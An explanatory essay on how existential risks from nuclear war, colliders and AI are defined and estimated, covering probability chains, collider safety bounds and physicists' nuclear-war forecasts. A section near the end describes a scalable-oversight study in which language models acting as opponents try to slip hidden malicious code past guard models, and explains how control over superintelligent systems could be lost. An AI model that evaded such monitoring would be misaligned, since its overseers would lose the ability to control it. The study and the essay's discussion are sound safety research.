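# Existential Risks from Nuclear War and Environmental Collapse: How Physicists and Risk Analysts Estimate Them, and How AI Compares

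## What counts as an existential risk and how its probability is stated

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses most of its potential. The human-made risks that researchers discuss most are nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term into academic use, applied it in *Existential Risks* (2002) to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord does not mean this wording to exclude animals, ecosystems or whatever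 might succeed *Homo sapiens*.

Physicists, climate scientists, forecasters and risk analysts have all estimated the probability of catastrophes, but often of different ones. One person may estimate the chance of a nuclear war next year, while another estimates the chance that AI ends human history by 2100. Comparing the two figures means little unless each estimate specifies what has to happen, how many people have to die, and whether the survivors rebuild.

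### Catastrophe, collapse, extinction

*Global catastrophe* is the loosest of the terms. It means an event that kills a large share of humanity, but writers disagree about how large. Forecasters usually set the threshold at 10% of the world's people within five years, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did in 2022. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets it at 25% and calls a loss of 10% "decimation", on the grounds that humanity has lost a tenth of its population before but never a quarter. The paper acknowledges that these thresholds are partly arbitrary. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, which is below both thresholds.

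*Civilisational collapse* is the loss of states, trade and industry across most of the world, whether or not they later return. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the collapse of a single society as a steep decline in its capacity to provide food, housing and security. Collapse and mass death usually occur together in these scenarios, but either could happen without the other.

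*Extinction* is the death of all humans, although some surveys also count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe as extinction, in part because humanity will inevitably die out at some point, and what matters is whether it does so too early.

*Existential catastrophe* therefore covers both premature extinction and permanent, drastic loss without extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorts the possibilities into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the highest level of technology open to it, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers. The other two, "flawed realization" and "subsequent ruination", concern civilisations that reach that level and then turn out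 badly. These two come up in arguments about AI but hardly ever in arguments about nuclear war or the environment.

To explain why permanence matters so much, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the war that kills everyone would deprive humanity of all that time. Readers who give no weight to people not yet born need not agree, and would judge the wars by their death tolls.

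This dependence on values has drawn criticism. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition deeply ambiguous, since nobody can say what would destroy humanity's potential without first saying what that potential is, and they consider it a poor foundation for science. *Democratising Risk* asks scholars to state the moral assumptions behind their risk analyses. The objection is reasonable, but everyone can recognise extinction, so it applies mainly to outcomes where survivors live on in a poorer or less free world. Judging those outcomes requires an agreed standard of what would count as a drastic loss.

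A *risk factor* makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the idea from Ord and gives the example of a war between great powers, which might not threaten the species but might still push the combatants to build more dangerous weapons. Climate change can work in a similar way. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for damage that a stable world could manage but that would become dire for a world trying to recover from a nuclear war.

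### One war under several definitions

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a study by Xia and colleagues in which a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, about a quarter of those now alive. Smoke from burning cities would dim the sun for years, and harvests would fail. Another modelling team expects less soot and a milder outcome. On Xia and colleagues' estimate, the war is a global catastrophe by the forecasters' definition and falls almost exactly on the threshold that Kemp and colleagues chose.

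A nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed 2 billion people would leave roughly 6 billion survivors. In 2002, Bostrom used a war between these two countries as his example of a nuclear exchange that is *not* an existential risk, because he thought it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. He wrote that before the estimate of 2 billion dead, and a toll that large makes recovery less safe to assume, but whether the war counts as an existential risk still depends on whether humanity would recover. Even for a war between Russia and the United States, where Xia and colleagues put the possible deaths above 5 billion, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider direct extinction unlikely. They do think nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats, which makes it a risk factor whether or not it is an existential risk in itself.

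### The chain of conditional probabilities

An existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war needs several things to go wrong in sequence, and the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

P(existential catastrophe through war) = P(war) × P(mass death | war) × P(no recovery | war and mass death)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 63%, that one such war in three would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and that humanity would fail to recover from one in fifty of the wars that deadly. The existential risk is the product of the three, about 0.4%. Quoting the 63% instead would overstate the risk by a factor of 150.

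*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which applies the same rule to catastrophes caused by AI, stresses that multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid even if the steps depend on one another, provided that every term concerns the same catastrophe. This condition is easy to break in practice. For example, an analyst might take the odds of recovery from a study of a limited regional war and multiply them by the probability of a full exchange between the superpowers, and the result would not be a valid estimate for either war.

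The chain can also miss some existential risks. A war that killed 5% of humanity and wrecked world trade for good would not pass the "mass death" step, yet it might end in permanent collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly describes how people could lose meaningful control to AI through gradual institutional change, with no catastrophe along the way. A full estimate has to add the probability of such routes to the product of the chain.

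In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute treats a nuclear war as having a range of possible severities. The probability that a war would be an existential catastrophe is then the probability that its severity exceeds some minimum. That probability is lower if the minimum is extinction rather than collapse, even though the war is the same. The minimum is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much destruction humanity could suffer and still rebuild.

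*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: a disaster starts doing damage, grows to global scale, and reaches everyone. Prevention works against the first stage, response against the second, and resilience against the third. The probabilities of the stages multiply, so halving any one of them halves the total probability of extinction (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2020). Food stores that doubled the odds of surviving the last stage would not necessarily halve the total, because that requires halving the probability that no one survives it.

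### From annual to cumulative probability

Many estimates for nuclear war are annual probabilities, the chance that the war happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The physicist David Gross states his estimate this way. Surveys about AI more often cover a whole century or the period up to a fixed date, so comparing the two requires converting them to the same time span.

Adding up the years does not work, since a hundred years at 1% would make war certain. The way to do it is to calculate the chance of escaping. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that the event happens at least once is

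1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of not happening in a century, which leaves about a 63% chance that it happens at least once.

| Annual probability | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Even odds after | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 693 years | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 years | 100 years |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 34 years | 50 years |

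People often confuse the last two columns. At 1% a year, the chance that the event has happened reaches 50% after about 69 years, while the average wait is 1/*p*, or 100 years. The average is longer because a few very long waits pull it up. Even after 68 years without the event, the chance of it happening in the next year is still 1%.

The formula can also convert a probability over a century into an annual one. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10% to 20%. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is about 0.1% to 0.2% a year.

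The formula assumes a constant yearly rate, but the chance of nuclear war is surely higher in a month of crisis than in a quiet one, and treaties, new weapons and changes of government all alter it. An analyst who knows the rate for each year can easily correct for this, because the yearly chances of avoiding war still multiply. Uncertainty about the rate causes more trouble. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average is still 1%, but the chance of war over a century is now the average of about 10% and 85%, or 47% instead of 63%. Each year without war is then some evidence for the lower rate.

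A constant yearly rate fits environmental damage even less well, because warming accumulates and one decade's emissions change the odds for later decades.

### Probability without precedent

Humanity has never gone extinct, so analysts can't estimate the probability of extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. This raises the question of what "a 1% chance" of extinction could mean.

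*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two interpretations of probability. For a frequentist, a probability reflects how often something happens over many repetitions. For a Bayesian, it is a degree of belief that a person starts with and revises by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Most work on existential risk is Bayesian because there are no repetitions to count. Bostrom defines the probability as the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence available now. In his example, a hungry lion either is or isn't in a dark cave, but someone who can't tell which still takes a risk by walking in.

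The historical record can sometimes set an upper limit on a risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate a limit for natural extinction risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 0.1% per century, the chance of surviving is about 10%, so rates above that are also unlikely.

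This argument covers asteroids and volcanoes, but not nuclear weapons, which humanity has lived with for about eighty years, or AI systems that do not exist yet. Those risks lack a frequency to estimate from, and their possible outcomes are also uncertain. *What are the odds?* (2025), a commentary on a model of AI catastrophe, separates risk from uncertainty and argues that part of the uncertainty is about which outcomes belong on the list. Even a careful estimate of every listed scenario can therefore omit the one that happens.

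### Ten methods and their ratings

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. They found ten methods for estimating it, some in use and others only promising, and rated each method on four criteria, using a four-point scale from very low to high. In the table, "rigour" means how well a method uses the available evidence, "uncertainty" how well it handles unknowns, "accessibility" how easily a small research group could apply it, and "utility" how much the results help policymakers.

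| Method | What the analyst does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general premises, such as humanity's likely place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects from past events, or multiplies a short chain of steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Splits a disaster into the failures needed for it and gives each a probability | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
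| Bayesian networks | Does the same while letting the failures influence one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reuses, say, a climate or epidemic model | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | States a personal judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Gives better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
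| Enhanced solicitation | Trains experts, or has them exchange reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Lets people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal, and a different panel might shift many of them by a step, but the underlying findings are harder to dismiss. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Using a model doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two sets of researchers used the same toy model to estimate the chance of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

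When a survey breaks a risk into a chain of conditional probabilities, the product of the median answers can differ substantially from the same group's median answer to a single question about the final outcome. For example, a group may estimate how likely superintelligence is (a system far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) and how likely it would be to cause extinction, but the product of those two medians may not match the group's median estimate that superintelligence will cause extinction. Prediction markets have a more basic problem, since nobody can collect winnings after human extinction.

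Beard and colleagues don't pick a best method overall. They would like more structured work with experts, above all the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers anonymously, reads a summary of everyone's reasons, and answers again. They also criticize researchers for repeating weak estimates when better ones exist.

In his reply, Baum accepts most of this and notes that the methods rated as producing good results are also rated as hard to use, so better numbers generally take more work. He then asks whether the numbers are worth having, since a measure that reduces a risk and has no downside is a good idea whatever the size of the risk. People often make the important decisions without a probability, and they may learn more from the analysis behind a figure than from the figure itself. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox grant the trade-off but argue that the field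 could easily improve on both counts. They had already listed some easy steps in their review, such as setting out one's reasoning and stating one's uncertainty.

Baum is right about measures that cost nothing, but few measures are free. A government or foundation that moves money from nuclear security to AI safety has judged the relative size of the two risks, even if nobody writes the judgement down.

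## Ruling out a catastrophe by calculation: the first atomic test and particle colliders

Physicists have occasionally had to ask whether one of their own experiments could destroy the world, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders. Both times they could calculate from known physical laws whether the disaster was possible at all, which nobody can do for a war.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

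In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might fuse hydrogen nuclei in the air and the sea, as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) recounts. Fusion releases energy, so the first nuclei to fuse could heat their neighbours until those fused too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin wrote up their answer to the problem in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, the year after the first test, but Hackaday places it about six months before the test.

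Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air gains energy from reactions between colliding nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy when fast electrons radiate. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes the hot region instead of keeping it hot. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists assumed the worst: that two nuclei react practically every time they touch, that each reaction releases a generous 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all of this energy stays where the reaction happened. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and near 10 MeV, or about 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains.

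Two more obstacles made up for that thin margin. A bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to such a temperature, which was far beyond any bomb then under consideration. In a hot region that large, escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy. The three also considered the hydrogen in clouds of steam from the oceans and judged it no more dangerous than nitrogen.

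This argument is strong because it requires knowing only how reactive nitrogen could possibly be, not how reactive it actually is. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed, and they wanted more work on the subject because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination.

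### Compton's "three in a million"

LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe. The number people remember comes from an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

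Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work. Bethe answered through an intermediary that LA-602 was definitive and that no meaningful probability could be assigned, because no plausible event could create the conditions for ignition. He thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's article, so he probably did give that figure. If so, he seriously believed that a three-in-a-million risk of ending the world was about the most the war effort could justify.

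### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it was due to start, people worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) tells how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them and, in the same comment, mentioned another speculative possibility, particles called strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but the press publicized the idea anyway. Brookhaven's director commissioned a safety review, which Wilczek wrote with three others.

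*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considers in a few lines whether a collision could create a black hole. A black hole forms when the ratio 2*GM*/*Rc*² reaches 1, where *M* is the mass, *R* the radius of the space it occupies, *G* the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. They assumed that all the energy of a collision was packed into the smallest space they could justify and got a ratio of 10⁻²², which is ten thousand billion billion times too small.

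A second scenario is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Strangelets were the hardest danger to rule out. A strangelet would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If it had negative electric charge, it would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe the possible end state as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth.

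For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to settle in ordinary matter and be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues found each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold, so they would be unlikely to condense in the heat of a collision. Using a model of how particles clump together after a collision, they put the chance that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

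The theory of strangelets is shakier than the theory of gravity, however, and both groups looked for evidence that relied on it less.

### Cosmic rays have already run the experiment

Cosmic rays are nuclei that fly through space at enormous speeds, and they have been hitting moons, stars and each other for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could destroy worlds, some of these natural collisions should already have done so.

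The argument is simplest for vacuum decay. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between heavy nuclei had happened close enough and long enough ago for their effects to have reached us. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Since the natural collisions did no harm, the chance that RHIC's would is at most around 2 × 10¹¹ divided by 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. That figure is for iron nuclei. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are ten billion times rarer, which weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Both bounds are so small that an error of many orders of magnitude would hardly matter.

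To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. But in a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and settle into the surrounding matter. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, the debris keeps moving at great speed. A fast strangelet would probably break apart before it could do any damage, in which case the Moon's survival would be weak evidence that RHIC is safe.

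Dar and colleagues avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, some of which meet head-on as the beams do in a collider. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars, which they would then destroy in something like a supernova. Let *p* be the chance that a single collision makes a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated that an average star would gather about 10¹⁶ × *p* slow strangelets. In a galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, over ten billion years, that comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* destroyed stars per year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years and would have noticed a 50% increase from strangelets. So *p* has to be below 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk from RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million.

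This bound also has a gap, which Jaffe and colleagues and Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, both discuss. The bound fails if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form. Strangelets made in space would then decay harmlessly, but one made at RHIC would still have time to stop and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues called this assumption "highly contrived". They also noted that a gap in a bound does not make dangerous strangelets more likely, and they ultimately relied on theory for their case.

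The supernova argument also gives less assurance about later machines. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin for the heavy-ion experiment planned at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the European laboratory CERN, was about 50,000 times smaller than RHIC's. They advised finding better arguments before the experiment ran.

### How small is small enough?

Before they called their bounds safe, neither group had worked out how small a risk of destroying the Earth would have to be. Kent found that hardly anyone had seriously asked. He proposed multiplying the probability by the number of people who would die. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million amounts to

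0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. Standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. Multiplying each published bound on the probability of catastrophe by the world's population gives the corresponding bound on expected deaths.

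| Scenario | Evidence | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay, gold on gold | Cosmic-ray collisions in space | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | Practically zero |
| Strangelet, iron on iron at lower energy | Survival of the Moon | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Strangelet, gold on iron at lower energy | Survival of the Moon | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Strangelet, iron on iron at RHIC's energy | Survival of the Moon | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
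| Strangelet, gold on iron at RHIC's energy | Survival of the Moon | 1 (no limit) | 6 billion |
| Strangelet, fast destruction of the Earth | Rate of supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

The last column gives upper bounds on the risk; the true risk may well be zero, as Kent himself stressed. He objected that physicists had presented weak bounds as strong reassurance. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The revised review dropped the remark after Kent criticised it, but in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to the old version. Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

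Kent took a stricter standard from British rules for nuclear waste, which did not tolerate more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. A disaster that kills six billion is roughly a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Giving full weight to future generations lowers the limit to about 10⁻²².

The CERN physicist Alvaro de Rujula, who helped derive the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. Others involved in the decisions at CERN and Brookhaven suggested accepting any risk smaller than that of extinction by asteroid, which Kent puts at around one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. He partly accepts a fairer objection, that he leaves out the benefits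 of research. Still, a laboratory that wants to claim a benefit worth 120 lives should have to say so in public, and Brookhaven had instead claimed that the risk was negligible.

### Only survivors can look back

Arguments from survival have another weakness. If catastrophes were common, most planets would be gone, but anyone able to study the question would live on one that had been lucky. The Earth's long history would look equally reassuring either way. (The same problem affects the record of nuclear near misses.)

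Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to correct for this by looking at when the Earth formed instead of how long it has lasted. If catastrophes kept sterilising parts of the universe, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, before much had been lost. Because the Earth formed relatively late compared with the estimated ages of other planets, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural events of this kind destroy a planet less than once per billion years. Combining this with the Brookhaven analysis, they put the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² per year. That bound corresponds to 0.006 expected deaths per year and is a thousand times higher than the limit Kent derived from the rules on nuclear waste.

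A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, disputes the bound, arguing that the inference works only for catastrophes that are as effective at preventing a planet from forming as at destroying it afterwards. Vacuum decay may qualify, since it would destroy both planets and the gas they form from. But if a hazard strikes only finished planets, early and late planets must survive it for the same few billion years before observers evolve, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the hazard's rate. The objection looks sound, and most of the mechanisms that Tegmark and Bostrom discuss strike only finished planets.

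### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, went after the probabilities themselves. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance *given that the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

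The report gives only P(X | A), which is one in a billion in their example. Suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is flawed. The first term is about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

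Improving the original calculation makes almost no difference to that total. Physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk at Oxford of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same two chances of one in a thousand, the results are:

| Probability if the argument is sound | Added by possible error | Total |
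|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | Just over 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in a million | About 10% |

One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They sort the errors into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The model can leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The calculation can also contain mistakes. The supernova argument for RHIC takes about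 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere.

The weak point of their approach is P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. If a proof that strangelets are harmless is flawed, several unlikely things must still be true before anyone is in danger, so one in a thousand may be much too high for P(X | not A). But replacing it with one in a million still leaves a total of about one in a billion, which is far more than 10⁻⁴⁰. Claims like 10⁻⁴⁰ therefore can't be taken at face value, although the formula doesn't establish that colliders are dangerous.

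The best protection against a flawed safety argument is to have several independent ones, because all of them would have to fail together. Ord and colleagues cite the 2008 safety study of the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano as a good example. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If it didn't, it should also be unable to shed its electric charge, and cosmic rays would have left similar charged black holes in the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

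Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis before the LHC started. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that established this. Critics objected that the same reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody can name a way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky and the two risks cancel out.

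### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark urged AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before releasing extremely powerful systems. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control* (2025) reported that he had made one himself and calculated a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system. The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number in Buck's interview.

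The paper examines a plan in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, each with a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. In one, the opponent hides malicious code in a program and the guard has to find it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven, and fitted curves showing how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. They then multiplied the chances of success at each step in the chain of supervisors.

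With a 400-point gap in general ability between the first guard and the final system, oversight succeeded about half the time in the best game and about one time in ten in the worst. Wider gaps generally lowered the success rate. The best result came from a debate game in which a judge guessing at random is right half the time, so it is less encouraging than it sounds.

These numbers are not a Compton constant, and Engels and colleagues do not present them as one. The models were prompted to role-play deception, the games were simple, and the calculation treats the links in the chain as independent. They propose repeating the exercise in realistic settings. They also point out that the risk compounds with repeated dangerous handovers. If each handover carried a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of staying in control would fall below one half after seven.

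A more recent mathematical model has the same gap between its equations and the world. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats AI capability and human oversight as two quantities that grow at different rates, and describes a case in which oversight fails to keep up even when runaway growth in capability is prevented. But it measures safety by the ratio of the two, a choice the paper calls "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment".

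The atmospheric calculation succeeded because conservation of energy applies to every fire, and even under the worst assumptions, nitrogen reactions could not release enough energy to sustain one. Nobody knows of a comparable law for AI. The worst assumption about a superintelligent system is that it gets past every safeguard, which gives an upper bound of 1 on the probability of catastrophe. That bound is as useless as the one derived from the Moon's survival for collisions of gold nuclei at RHIC's energy. AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, since no one has observed other civilisations building such systems and surviving.

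Physics can predict what a warhead does once it explodes, but it can't predict the probability of nuclear war, which depends on what leaders decide, what their warning systems show and how frightened they are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that probabilities for AI risk have to come from the imprecise and contested judgement of experts, because nothing better is available and the decisions can't wait. The same applies to other risks of this kind, including nuclear war. The resulting estimates are usually far larger than one in a million, so the uncertainty lies in the estimates themselves, and the small correction for a hidden flaw hardly changes them.

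## Physicists' personal estimates and public warnings

In April 2026 the physicist David Gross put the chance of nuclear war at about 2% a year and told a journalist that she had about 35 years left. Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hugh David Politzer and Frank Wilczek. Wilczek helped write the Brookhaven safety review, which could draw on physical laws and cosmic-ray data, whereas Gross was judging how governments would behave and called his own figure crude.

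### Gross's 35 years

The figure comes from Tia Ghose's Live Science interview with Gross, *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*. Ghose asked whether physicists would be closer to a unified theory of all the forces in 50 years, and Gross told her she probably wouldn't live that long.

Gross started from earlier estimates of 1% a year, which he said experts still gave after the Cold War, when treaties limited the American and Russian arsenals. He doubled this to 2% because things have got so much worse since, citing the loss of the treaties, the war in Ukraine, the bombing of Iran, a near-war between India and Pakistan, and the complications of having nine nuclear powers. He named no study as the source of the 1%, and nothing in his list explains why the risk should have doubled instead of rising by half or fivefold. He said he would like a solid estimate, and that he thought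 2% was conservative.

A constant 2% a year gives even odds of war after about 34 years and an average wait of 50, so Gross's 35 years is a half-life, although he called it an "expected lifetime" and an editor's note in Live Science explained it as an average. He made the same slip in Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a 'theory of everything'*, where he gave the mean lifetime at a 1% annual risk as 67 years instead of 100. His descriptions of longer periods are also gloomier than his own rate implies:

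| Period | Gross on the chance of living that long | Chance of no nuclear war at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | "very small" | 36% |
| 100 years | "very small" | 13% |
| 200 years | "infinitesimal" | 2% |

The bigger problem is that he treats the expected time until a nuclear war as people's remaining life expectancy. He told Scientific American that he was assuming a nuclear war would kill the person, and called this "a pretty safe assumption". If that were right, a baby who would otherwise live to 80 would live about 40 years on average, so 35 would be a reasonable rough estimate of a child's life expectancy. But later in the same interview he worried about a small nuclear war that would kill "only" a few hundred million people. Such a war would count towards his 2% just as a full exchange between Russia and the United States would, but more than nine in ten people would survive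 it.

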